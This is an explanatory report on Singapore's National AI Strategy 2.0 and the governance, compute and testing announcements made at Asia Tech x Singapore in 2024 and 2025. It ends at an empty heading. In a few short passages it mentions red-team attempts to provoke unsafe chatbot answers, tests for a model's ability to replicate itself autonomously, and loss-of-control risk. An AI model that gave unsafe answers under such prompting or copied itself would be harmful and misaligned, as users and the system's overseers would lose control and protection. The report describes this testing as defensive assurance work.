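# Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0 and the announcements made at Asia Tech x Singapore

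## What the strategy of December 2023 promised, and the role it gave to ATxSG

Singapore's second National AI Strategy, or NAIS 2.0, is the government's plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and later prime minister, launched it on 4 December 2023. It followed a first strategy from 2019 and commits the government to 15 numbered actions over three to five years. Some concern the supply of engineers, researchers and chips, and others the testing, regulation and security of AI systems.

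Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) is an annual, government-backed technology event. NAIS 2.0 names it as one of the places where Singapore will present its approach to AI. Ministers have since also used it to report on the strategy and, in May 2026, to revise it. How much of the strategy their announcements deliver depends on what the 2023 text committed the government to. The text lists its actions by number, but several of them are vague.

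### The event before the strategy

Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) first took place in July 2021. It combined two older events, Smart Nation Innovation Week and ConnecTechAsia, according to *Inaugural Asia Tech x Singapore event convenes leaders across governments and businesses*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA is the state agency that develops Singapore's digital economy and regulates its telecommunications and media. It organises ATxSG with Informa, a British events company, and the Singapore Tourism Board supports the event. The ATxSG website lists three parts: ATxSummit, ATxEnterprise and a year-round programme called ATxInspire.

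Informa runs ATxEnterprise at the Singapore EXPO. IMDA hosts ATxSummit, the governmental part, where ministers give keynotes and hold roundtables. In 2022 IMDA also hosted a companion conference on AI called ATxAI, according to its *Asia Tech x Singapore 2022 to convene with global speaker line-up* (2022). The summit is invitation-only, and Wong opened the 2023 edition, according to Rosette Media's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2023* (2023). IMDA also writes most of Singapore's guidance on AI governance. A governance announcement at ATxSummit is therefore often the agency presenting its own work to guests it has invited, which matters when ministers cite such announcements as progress.

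The event's connection with AI governance is older than NAIS 2.0. AI Verify, Singapore's framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems, was launched in 2022. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, announced it at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, six days before that year's ATxSG opened. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the announcement to 25 May 2022. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, however, Teo (2025) said that "AI Verify was launched at ATx in 2022".

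Companies run AI Verify on their own systems. The toolkit combines technical tests with checks on the company's processes, and produces a report that shows the developer's claims about the system alongside the results. It covers transparency (including unintended bias), safety and resilience, and human accountability. MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) stated that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. (MDDI, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024.) By the time of the 2022 statement, ten companies, including Google, Meta and Singapore Airlines, had tried the toolkit or commented on it.

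At ATxSG on 1 June 2022, Teo announced an international pilot to improve AI Verify and develop benchmarks with a wider group of companies. She also launched the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) put the centre's funding at S$50 million and described its subjects as trustworthy AI and technologies that protect privacy while people analyse data. In December 2023, NAIS 2.0 promised government work on both subjects, which already had a funded research centre.

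On 7 June 2023, Teo told the ATxAI conference at ATxSG that Singapore would make AI Verify open source and set up an AI Verify Foundation to steer its development. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) and the foundation both list seven premier members: IMDA, Aicadium (the AI centre of the state investor Temasek), IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Several of these firms sell the kind of AI systems the toolkit is meant to test, so they bring expertise the foundation could hardly get elsewhere, but they also gain a say in the tests. On the same day, IMDA and Aicadium released a discussion paper on generative AI, an early step towards the governance framework of 2024.

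The strategy's slogan has a similar history to AI Verify's. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, recalled that three years earlier, "on this stage", she had spoken of "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". The published text of her ATxAI address, Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the first half of the phrase but doesn't include the second, though she may have used the full version elsewhere at the event. Her recollection is broadly right in substance, because the speech argued that government should lead in adopting AI, that the country needed both deep technical skills and learning by doing, and that it should shield society from the most serious risks. She compared safeguards to brakes and seatbelts, which make people more willing to use the road. These ideas reappeared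 as policy in the strategy six months later.

### Two goals and fifteen actions

Wong launched NAIS 2.0 at the opening dinner of the first Singapore Conference on AI, a meeting of researchers, companies and officials. MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) lists the strategy's two goals: "excellence", which means building real strength in a few selected areas of AI, and "empowerment", which means equipping people and businesses to use AI with confidence and discernment. The vision refers to the Public Good, the strategy's term for uses of AI that serve society, including worthwhile ones that the market would not pay for.

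The 2019 strategy centred on flagship national projects in fields such as health and education. *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry that Singapore's national contact point supplied to the OECD's policy database, describes three shifts from that approach. The government came to see AI as a necessity rather than an opportunity, its ambition became global, and it moved from single projects to the whole system of talent, infrastructure and institutions around them.

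That last shift explains the document's layout. The strategy has three "systems": the organisations that drive AI activity, the people, and the infrastructure and environment. These are divided into ten areas of work, called "enablers", which contain the 15 actions. Smart Nation's official one-page summary, *Harnessing AI for the public good*, lists the actions' titles.

| Enabler | Action | What would show delivery |
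|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1. Attract AI Centres of Excellence in companies; explore sector-wide ones | New centres, no target number |
| Industry | 2. Strengthen AI start-ups and attract accelerators | New programmes, no target number |
| Government | 3. Improve public service productivity | No measure given |
| Research | 4. Update national AI research plans | A new plan |
| Talent | 5. Attract top AI creators | A dedicated recruiting team; no number of recruits |
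| Talent | 6. Enlarge the pool of AI practitioners | 15,000 practitioners |
| Capabilities | 7. Intensify AI adoption by enterprises | No measure given |
| Capabilities | 8. Train workers sector by sector | New programmes, no target number |
| Placemaking | 9. Establish an "iconic" AI site | A physical site |
| Compute | 10. "Significantly" increase high-performance compute | More capacity, amount unstated; a roadmap for green data centres |
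| Data | 11. Build data services and privacy technology | Research support, sandboxes, guidelines |
| Data | 12. Unlock government data for the Public Good | An assessment of a "data concierge" |
| Trusted Environment | 13. Ensure fit-for-purpose regulation | Updated frameworks; a common platform for regulators |
| Trusted Environment | 14. Raise the security baseline | Updated cybersecurity toolkits, later standards |
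| Leader in Thought and Action | 15. Be an ambitious and pragmatic international partner | No measure given |

### Talent, compute, research and data

Only Action 6 has a number in its title, a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, meaning the data scientists, machine learning scientists and engineers who build and deploy AI systems. EDB's *Singapore updates AI strategy with aim to contribute globally valuable breakthroughs*, a Straits Times report on the site of the state's Economic Development Board, put the existing pool at about 4,500, so the government aimed to slightly more than triple it. It planned to do this through a larger AI Apprenticeship Programme, more placements in companies, retraining, and continued openness to foreign workers. Because it could reach the target partly by recruiting abroad, the total alone would not show how many Singaporeans had gained new skills. The action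 has no deadline of its own. Government of Singapore's *NAIS update*, the revision of May 2026, gives the period as "over five years", the upper end of the original three-to-five-year span, which puts the date at the end of 2028.

Action 5 concerns a much smaller group, the top-tier researchers and engineers whom the strategy calls "creators". The government promised a dedicated team to find them and help them settle in, along with flexible arrangements such as part-time posts split between industry and academia. It set no quota. In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) said that the numbers would not be large but a few such people could have an outsized effect on the research culture.

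On computing power, the Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) notes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, were scarce, and that data centres use power, water, carbon and land, all limited in Singapore. Under Action 10, the government would deepen partnerships with chipmakers and cloud companies, reserve enough electricity and carbon budget for data centres, and draw up a roadmap towards net-zero ones. It would also manage a small share of GPUs itself for research, innovation and the Public Good. Readers can check whether the roadmap exists, but it is harder to judge whether compute has risen "significantly", because the action gives no baseline or target and almost any increase could count as significant.

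Under Action 4, the government promised to update the national AI research plans, covering priorities, links between universities and industry, talent, compute and international collaboration. The strategy's three themes for basic research are Reasoning AI, Resource-Efficient AI and Responsible AI. Wong described Responsible AI as work to make AI trustworthy and safe, reduce bias, increase reliability and allow auditors to examine systems. Safety research was therefore part of one of the three basic research themes from the start, though Action 4 does not specify how much money each would get.

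The two data actions differ considerably in how firmly they commit the government. Action 11 commits it to support research on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a business draw insights from other people's data without exposing private information. Examples include federated learning, where a model learns from several datasets that stay with their owners, and homomorphic encryption, where a computer calculates on data that stays encrypted. The government would also issue guidelines and expand sandboxes, in which firms try a technology under supervision.

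Under Action 12, the government will "selectively" open more public sector data for AI. The action's most concrete idea is a data concierge, an office that would help researchers and companies find government datasets and broker agreements where the data are closed. The concierge might also ask agencies to collect new data for a client, or act as a trusted go-between for private firms that want to pool theirs. The government committed only to "assess the feasibility" of this idea.

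### Risk, and the argument against licensing

The strategy covers risks ranging from poorly performing models and disputes over the fair use of material to "loss of control and existential risks", meaning that people could no longer direct AI or that it could threaten humanity's survival. It says Singapore is open to all perspectives on these risks but will "for a start" prioritise reliability and security. AI systems should be reliable, resilient and aligned with appropriate human and cultural values, and nobody should be able to use them for harmful ends such as scams, cyberattacks and disinformation.

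Wong's speech follows the same pattern. He foresaw machines with human-level abilities, self-awareness and independent decision-making. The dangers he then listed were deepfakes, scams, cyberattacks, misinformation, and models that work 99% of the time and wreak havoc in the remaining 1%. These priorities are understandable for a government that buys and uses AI much more than it builds the largest models, but they leave the severe risks acknowledged with little plan for addressing them.

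He also explained why Singapore would not begin with strict regulation. Governments had largely left social media alone, he said, and everyone was now suffering from the resulting cyberbullying, harm to young people's mental health and fake news. He warned against overreacting by regulating AI too strictly, because AI is so general that its future uses are very hard to predict, and regulators could not keep up with every change. For example, he thought a rule that would license AI systems only if they "prove they will cause no harm" would very likely stifle innovation altogether.

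The argument is sound against that particular rule. No developer can prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm, so the licence would amount to a ban. The argument is much weaker against milder duties that Wong did not discuss, such as compulsory pre-release testing or compulsory reporting of serious incidents. His own example also weakens his case somewhat, because the uses of social media were hard to predict too, and by his account holding back was the mistake there. As a middle course, he proposed sandboxes, guard rails against systemic risks, and rules that would change with the technology. He did not say how many of the guard rails would be binding, and ministers were still weighing a general AI law in 2026.

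### Regulation, security and a stage for both

Action 13 turns this outlook into a list of tasks, and most later governance announcements at ATxSG relate to it. The government would update AI Verify and the Model AI Governance Framework, its voluntary guidelines for organisations, to deal with new risks such as those of generative AI. It would also clarify who is responsible for what along the AI supply chain, from model developers to the companies that deploy their models. With partners, it would research evaluations and alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values people intend). It would pilot watermarks for AI-generated content and model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's properties, and help develop a domestic industry of firms that test, inspect and certify AI.

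Rules would vary with the risk. The strategy contrasts AI that improves a video game with AI that helps managers choose whom to hire, and proposes a common platform where the regulators of different sectors can coordinate. Near the end of the list, the government says it will "consider updates to broader standards and laws to support effective AI use". A new framework or a working platform for regulators would be easy to verify, but the government could keep its promise to consider legislation without changing any law.

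Publishing a framework is also easier than putting it into practice. Action 13 does not specify how many companies should follow the voluntary guidelines or which failure rates testing should reduce. Without such measures, an updated document is clearer evidence of activity than of safety.

Action 14 applies similar methods to security. In the short term, the government would update cybersecurity toolkits and advise the owners of AI systems on protecting them. In the longer term, it would write technical guidelines with industry, develop standards, and set up joint "red teams", groups that deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Here too, the outputs are specific, but the strategy gives no way to measure the intended outcome, a higher baseline of security.

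ATxSG appears by name in Action 15, which deals with Singapore's standing abroad. The government would build technical cooperation with selected countries and companies, take part in multilateral forums, and help the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes, build their own AI capabilities. It would also "actively profile Singapore's approaches to AI" at conferences such as ATxSG and the Singapore Conference on AI.

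Under Action 15, ATxSG serves as a showcase. Almost any governance announcement at the event helps to deliver Action 15 simply because a minister makes it there, before foreign guests, so a more demanding test is whether it also delivers something under another action. The strategy promises to "continually review" its actions, but that promise includes no date or reviewer. Action 15 does not require progress reports at the event either, so when ministers began to give them at the ATxSummit, they chose what to report.

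## The 2024 edition: a framework for generative AI and a plan for data centres

On 30 May 2024, Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat opened the first ATxSG since the launch of NAIS 2.0. In his speech, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Asia Tech x Singapore 2024* (Heng, 2024), he mentioned the strategy in a single sentence, as a plan to speed up AI research and develop talent and infrastructure, and did not report on its progress. He then launched a separate national strategy for quantum technology, worth close to S$300 million. Later in the speech, he announced a governance framework for generative AI, a plan for data centres, and a guide to AI governance for small states. These were the announcements most relevant to NAIS 2.0, though he did not connect them with it.

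Heng traced the new framework to the Model AI Governance Framework of 2019 rather than to NAIS 2.0. That is a fair account of its origins, since IMDA had co-written a discussion paper on generative AI six months before NAIS 2.0. But Action 13 of the strategy was a commitment to update the 2019 framework for the risks of generative AI, and the announcement fulfilled it.

### Nine dimensions, all voluntary

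Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other media. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released a draft framework for international comment on 16 January 2024, six weeks after the strategy. The final text, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, came out on the day of Heng's speech. Its many acknowledged contributors include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the US Department of Commerce, and film and music industry associations. On copyright, where these contributors' interests clash most directly, the framework recommends open dialogue without endorsing a position.

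The framework is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The AI Verify Foundation describes it as "a set of practical suggestions" and a first step towards more detailed guidelines. Its nine parts, called dimensions, do not follow the strategy's numbering, so the matches below are based on their content.

| Dimension | Main proposals | Nearest actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Companies divide responsibility by degree of control; governments consider liability law and insurance | 13 |
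| Data | Regulators explain how privacy law applies to training data; dialogue on copyright | 11, 13 |
| Trusted development and deployment | Developers disclose data, test results, risks and safeguards on a "food label" | 13 |
| Incident reporting | Channels for reporting flaws; notice of serious incidents | 13 |
| Testing and assurance | Outside testers, common standards, later accreditation | 13 |
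| Security | Secure design, filters on users' inputs, forensic tools | 14 |
| Content provenance | Watermarks and protected records of where content came from | 13 |
| Safety and alignment research | Faster research through international cooperation | 4, 13, 15 |
| AI for Public Good | Wider access, public services, worker training, greener computing | 3, 7, 8, 15 |

The framework closely matches parts of Action 13. Its "food label" is much the same as the model cards the strategy promised to pilot, and its provenance dimension covers the strategy's watermarks and their limits. In 2024 only the company that had embedded a watermark could read it, and people could strip provenance data from a file. The framework offers less on Action 14. Its security dimension mostly describes tools that still had to be developed, so the toolkits and standards that Action 14 promised would have to come from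 elsewhere.

### Who answers for harm, and who reports it

On accountability, IMDA and the foundation borrow the "shared responsibility model" from cloud computing, in which the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures the application. AI companies would likewise divide their duties before release, according to how much control each one has. Model developers would lead this work because they know their models best. Deployers, the companies that offer AI applications to users, would have duties of their own. For example, they should download open-weights models, whose trained parameters are public, only from reputable platforms, to avoid copies that someone has tampered with.

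This division will not cover every harm, so the framework also discusses compensation. Some developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had begun to underwrite copyright claims arising from the use of their products. Governments could update their laws to make it easier for injured users to prove damage, as the EU was then trying to do. No-fault insurance, which pays out whoever is to blame, might cover any remaining harms.

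Under Action 13, the government promised to clarify who is responsible for what along the supply chain. The framework bases responsibility on how much control each party has, but according to a footnote, the details "will need to be worked out gradually". The principle is sensible, because a developer can retrain a model and a deployer usually can't. Letting developers lead in working out the details is riskier, since they benefit whenever a duty falls to someone else.

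The framework proposes that developers let outside researchers report safety flaws before they cause an incident. Developers should then follow the software industry's custom, which is typically to fix and publish a flaw within 90 days and credit the finder. Organisations should also have internal procedures for reporting and repair after an incident. They might also notify the public and the government, depending on the damage and how far AI was involved.

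IMDA and the foundation consider it essential to define the "severe AI incidents" that would trigger a formal report, but they propose no definition. One reference point they cite is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Singaporean framework sets no comparable deadline or threshold, and it names no Singaporean body to receive the reports.

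### Testing, and research on alignment

Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, so the framework encourages them to use outside testers as well. At first these testers would run the same benchmarks as the developers. International standards bodies could later codify the methods, and an accreditation scheme would eventually certify that the testers are competent and independent. IMDA and the foundation had already recommended an initial set of evaluations in October 2023, covering robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance.

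The quality of the available tests limits what third-party testing can achieve. The framework acknowledges that benchmarks and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment, and that testing for dangerous capabilities is lacking. An accredited outsider who runs weak tests is independent of the developer but will miss the same risks. Still, this dimension made Action 13's promise of a domestic testing industry somewhat more concrete, and IMDA took it further in 2025 by having testers examine real applications.

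The proposals on safety and alignment research concern governments and research institutes more than companies. One line of work aims to train better-aligned models. The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In a newer variant, another AI gives the feedback, following principles that people have set. A second line examines models after training. It includes early tests for abilities such as autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help, and research into a model's internal workings to find the source of bad behaviour. AI companies did most alignment research at the time, so IMDA and the foundation wanted governments to map the field, agree on priorities and pool scarce talent.

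The framework is more specific about severe risks than NAIS 2.0 is. It refers to "future catastrophic risks" and identifies abilities to look for. It also suggests that policymakers set risk thresholds above which advanced models would face additional oversight, which is as close as it comes to proposing binding rules. But it attaches no Singaporean research project or budget to these ideas, so it can't substitute for the updated national research plan under Action 4.

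### The AI Safety Institute and the small states

One institution for this research already existed when Heng spoke. The framework lists Singapore, with the UK, the US and Japan, among the countries that had set up AI safety institutes or equivalents. Singapore's was the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which Teo had launched at ATxSG in 2022 and IMDA later designated as the institute. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to 22 May 2024, eight days before the summit opened. IMDA's factsheet, *Digital Trust Centre* (2024), carries the same date.

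The institute was therefore not an ATxSG announcement. Its timing points instead to the AI Seoul Summit, where ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May to launch an international network for AI safety science. The UK government already listed Singapore's institute among those the network would bring together. Its work falls under Action 13's promise of research with partners on evaluations and alignment, although NAIS 2.0 had no action devoted to a safety institute. The institute also serves Action 15, because it gave foreign institutes a counterpart in Singapore. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* describes one resulting agreement, which covers safety research, international norms, testing frameworks and knowledge exchange between the two countries' institutes.

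According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the institute leads the country's AI evaluation and testing work in partnership with IMDA. IMDA also co-wrote the framework and helped fund the centre, along with the National Research Foundation, a state funder of science. In the framework, IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, regulator and "social leveller". These close ties should help research findings inform policy quickly, but they could also make it awkward for the institute to publish results that reflect badly on IMDA's guidance or the industry it promotes.

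The playbook for small states, which Singapore would write with Rwanda, responded more directly to Action 15's promise to help the Forum of Small States. Thian (2024), in *Singapore announces funding for quantum, AI updates, and more*, reported that it was due by the end of 2024 and would cover the secure design, development, evaluation and implementation of AI systems under the constraints small states face. Two days before the ATxSummit, Singapore had also arranged for small states to meet members of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. For larger partners, IMDA said it would map the generative AI framework to the G7's Hiroshima principles so that companies could more easily work with both.

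### The Green Data Centre Roadmap

Under Action 10, the government promised a roadmap for green data centres and enough electricity and carbon budget for them to grow. Heng launched that roadmap in the same speech. In it, IMDA (2024) sets a goal of adding at least 300 megawatts (MW) "in the near term" to the existing total of about 1,400 MW, an increase of roughly a fifth. Janil Puthucheary (2024), then a senior minister of state, told the ATxSummit Digital Sustainability Forum that another 200 MW or more could go to data centres that use green energy. He put data centres' share of Singapore's electricity consumption at 7%.

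Puthucheary used the phrase "AI for the Public Good" at the summit but did not name the strategy either. He made the link four days later at a Google event, where he said that the roadmap "supports our ambitions for the digital economy and NAIS 2.0" (Puthucheary, 2024, *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at 'Sustainable Data Centres with Google'*). In both speeches he traced the roadmap to the Digital Connectivity Blueprint of June 2023, so Action 10 had taken over a plan that was already under way.

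Operators in Singapore have to compete for capacity. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on energy and land. After it lifted the moratorium, it ran a pilot call for applications in 2022 and awarded 80 MW to four operators a year later (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). The roadmap announced further rounds but did not specify how they would work. An IMDA spokesperson quoted in DCD's *Singapore lays the groundwork for smart data center growth* said the agencies were still "studying various options".

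The second call opened on 1 December 2025, eighteen months after the roadmap, with at least 200 MW on offer. According to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), applicants had to show how they would strengthen Singapore as a hub for technologies such as AI, contribute to the economy, and draw at least half their power from approved low-carbon sources, such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen. On 21 August 2026, EDB and IMDA provisionally allocated 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. The agencies had received more than 20 proposals, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), and would review the need for another call in 18 to 24 months.

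The plan puts a figure on the promised power. It handles carbon through conditions on fuel and efficiency, but does not state how much data centres may emit. The near term is also turning out to mean several years. Koh reports that Equinix expects to open the data centre it won in the pilot round by the end of 2026, more than three years after the award. At that pace, the capacity allocated in August 2026 would come into use in late 2029, after the strategy's five years have ended.

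Some analysts doubted from the start that 300 MW was enough. The research firm BMI, cited by DCD, counted 2,500 MW under construction in neighbouring markets, including 1,800 MW in the Malaysian state of Johor. In *Is Singapore doing enough in the data centre race?*, Mah replied that Singapore was not trying to become a centre for training large AI models, and wanted the talent and know-how without the carbon footprint. That is a reasonable aim for a small island with little renewable energy. It also means new data centres might do little for the other half of Action 10, the promise of significantly more high-performance compute.

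### Megawatts and computing power

Data centre capacity is measured in electrical power. Computing power is the number of operations that chips can carry out each second, and the amount a megawatt provides depends first on how much electricity the building uses for cooling and other support systems. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a ratio of 2.0, only 50 MW of every 100 MW drawn reaches the equipment. At 1.3, the level IMDA wants all data centres to achieve within ten years, about 77 MW does.

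IMDA notes that even this ratio is insufficient because it does not measure how much work the equipment does with the power, and newer chips do more with the same amount. The type of work also matters. A server can store bank records or run an AI model, and a rack of AI equipment can need from 20 to over 100 kilowatts, while server racks averaged 8.4 kilowatts in 2020. Commercial data centres in Singapore also serve customers across the region, so a new one full of AI chips may not add any computing capacity that local researchers can use.

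The government funded access to chips separately. In his budget speech of 16 February 2024, Wong announced more than S$1 billion over five years for AI compute, talent and industry development. MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024) set aside up to S$500 million for high-performance compute under the strategy's Compute enabler, but did not specify a number of chips. In October 2024, the National Research Foundation allocated S$270 million over three years to the National Supercomputing Centre, partly to build machines equipped for AI (Chia, 2024).

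In November 2024, He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how much AI-specific computing power Singapore's data centres had. Teo's written answer, MDDI's *Current and Projected AI-Specific Computing Power Available and Plans for National Cloud* (2024), gave the 1.4 gigawatts of total capacity and the planned 300 MW. It gave no total for AI compute, on the grounds that the amount depends on workloads and "changes dynamically". It did give a figure of 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion calculations a second, for the supercomputing centre's new ASPIRE 2A and 2A+ machines. Teo's reason is fair for commercial data centres, where customers can change what they run from one day to the next. But she could have given an estimate for a single date, which would have supplied the baseline that Action 10 lacks.

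## The 2025 edition: a progress report on the strategy, and tests of real AI applications

In her keynote at the fifth ATxSG on 28 May 2025, Josephine Teo offered "some reflections on Singapore's journey" since the launch of NAIS 2.0, a strategy Heng had barely mentioned a year earlier. She covered industry first, then the public service, governance and international work. She did not go through the 15 actions one by one or mention the target of 15,000 AI practitioners.

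### Demand before chips

Teo began with what she called the "obsession" with GPUs at the time of the launch. She accepted that a country needs some computing capacity and that governments often boost supply early in an innovation cycle. But she thought demand needed more nurturing, because demand sustains supply. Few businesses knew at first what AI could do for them, and they could only find out by using it. The government therefore looked for companies with bold plans and helped pay for their experiments. Early savings then won support inside those companies for the next round of experiments.

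The argument works well for commercial computing, since cloud companies build where they expect customers. It is weaker for university researchers and public-interest projects, which may need chips they cannot pay for. NAIS 2.0 had promised to manage a share of GPUs for those users. The argument also moved attention away from Action 10, on which Teo gave no figures. In practice, the government subsidised both demand and supply. The S$150 million Enterprise Compute Initiative, launched in the 2025 budget, gives companies cloud credits, AI tools and advice from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026, according to the Singapore government.

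Teo cited "significant reported gains in productivity and cost savings" for industry but gave no amounts. Her most concrete evidence that the strategy was being carried out was for Action 1. Leading companies had set up AI Centres of Excellence, and manufacturing, which makes up about a fifth of the economy, had a sector-wide centre.

Teo also said that about 50,000 public officers, a third of the total, used the government's in-house version of ChatGPT each month, and that officers had built over 16,000 chatbots. She said the home affairs agencies had identified more than 300 uses for AI and set aside over S$400 million for the promising ones. Two days before the speech, the agencies had committed another S$100 million for AI-enabled humanoid robots that could take on dangerous work such as search and rescue. These figures measure use and spending. Action 3 promised higher productivity,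 but all Teo said about productivity was that drafting and research took less time than before.

### Language models for Southeast Asia

Teo argued that industry needed some things no single company would build alone. Her example was SEA-LION, a family of language models that the national programme AI Singapore trains on Southeast Asian languages. The region has more than 1,200 languages and dialects, and the largest commercial models handle many of them poorly. Regional partners contributed data, and AI Singapore released the models as open source. Teo reported over 200,000 downloads, though many downloads don't lead to use. By May 2026 the Singapore government knew of more than 60 deployments, which is a more informative figure, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo had built its own model on SEA-LION.

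At the keynote Teo also launched the second version of MERaLiON, a model from the state research agency A\*STAR that accepts speech and text. It added Malay, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Indonesian to English, Mandarin and Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), and it can follow sentences that mix languages. Teo said this made it relevant to the roughly 450 million people who mainly speak these languages.

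Both models fit the strategy's idea of the Public Good because the market had not filled the gap. None of the strategy's actions is specifically about either model. The closest are Action 4, on research, and Action 15, on international partnership.

### AI Verify and the American framework

On governance, Teo repeated the strategy's view that people and companies adopt AI more readily when they trust it. She mentioned a new law against AI deepfakes in elections, but most of her examples were voluntary tools. The first was the update to AI Verify that Action 13 had promised. IMDA had extended its testing framework to cover generative AI and new risks such as leaks of personal data, toxic output and hallucinations, which are false statements worded as fact.

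The framework is a checklist of processes, organised under 11 principles of AI governance. One item is regular testing for safety and possible harms. A company using the checklist records how it meets each item. IMDA also published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the checklist's items to those in the generative AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two agencies had already mapped an earlier pair of documents to each other in 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

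The crosswalk shows a company that has done the work for one framework how much of it counts towards the other. Teo said it would help businesses "meet their AI safety obligations in both countries". "Obligations" is too strong, since both frameworks are voluntary. The crosswalk reduces paperwork for companies that already want to comply but doesn't give other companies a new reason to do so.

### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

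The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how testing AI applications works in practice. They announced it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and released the findings at the ATxSummit on 29 May, the day after Teo's speech.

The organisers thought most testing concentrated on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, and neglected the products. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons why this matters. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk, so a model that is good enough for the helpdesk may be dangerous in the hospital. A product also connects the model to databases, filters and other software, and each connection can fail.

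The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not only the underlying model or the company's paperwork. Twelve of the 17 applications served the organisation's own staff, and a person stayed involved in the workflow in 12 of the 17. The pilot therefore provides less evidence about systems that deal with the public unsupervised.

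Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. The most common choice was inaccurate or unreliable output, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. At Changi Airport, one firm invented typical travellers and generated large numbers of questions they might ask the airport's chatbot, while another made thousands of attempts to provoke unsafe answers. The testers also counted questions that the chatbot wrongly refused to answer. A Malaysian company had testers attack its customer service bot with prompts about local religious and racial sensitivities, which a standard American benchmark would be unlikely to cover.

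Participants found running the tests easier than deciding what to test. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable data, and ready-made benchmarks rarely fitted. Most testers used a language model to grade the application's answers, because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of them. The model can make grading mistakes, so human experts had to check samples of its grades.

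The design work left little time for the tests. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, although two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. An application that fails in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure. Three hundred clean results are therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but poor evidence about rarer failures, since an application that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 300 tests about three times in four.

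In a guest essay in the report, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. It would actually take roughly 92,000 random prompts, since 10,000 give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. Testers can find failures more efficiently by targeting likely weak spots, as several did in the pilot, but the failure rate in those tests no longer estimates how often ordinary users will encounter one.

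### A hospital's report summariser

One of the applications, from Changi General Hospital, reads reports on a colonoscopy and on the tissue examined afterwards, extracts eight key facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American medical guidelines. If it miscounts the polyps, a patient could be called back too late. The application runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude through Pair, the government's AI platform.

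The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a general open-source measure of quality and wanted to know whether it could rely on the score. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe replaced that score with two tests. One compared each extracted fact with the medical experts' answer, and the other compared the application's recommendation with the correct one. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as computer code, which always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, so it could check whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts it had extracted.

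The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Several facts can each be enough to justify the same follow-up, so an error in one of them may not change the advice for one patient but may change it for another. A tester who looked only at the final advice would have counted these cases as successes and overestimated the system. SoftServe also found signs that the model was more accurate when it extracted the facts one at a time.

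The work took about 30 hours and used roughly 100 anonymised reports. SoftServe and the hospital considered this sample too small to cover the variety of real documents, and suggested using 1,000 to measure real-world accuracy. They kept the error rate confidential, as did all the other pairs, because IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results". Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it prevents the public from knowing how many of the 17 applications did well, or whether any deployer later fixed or withdrew one.

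### From the pilot to an accredited industry

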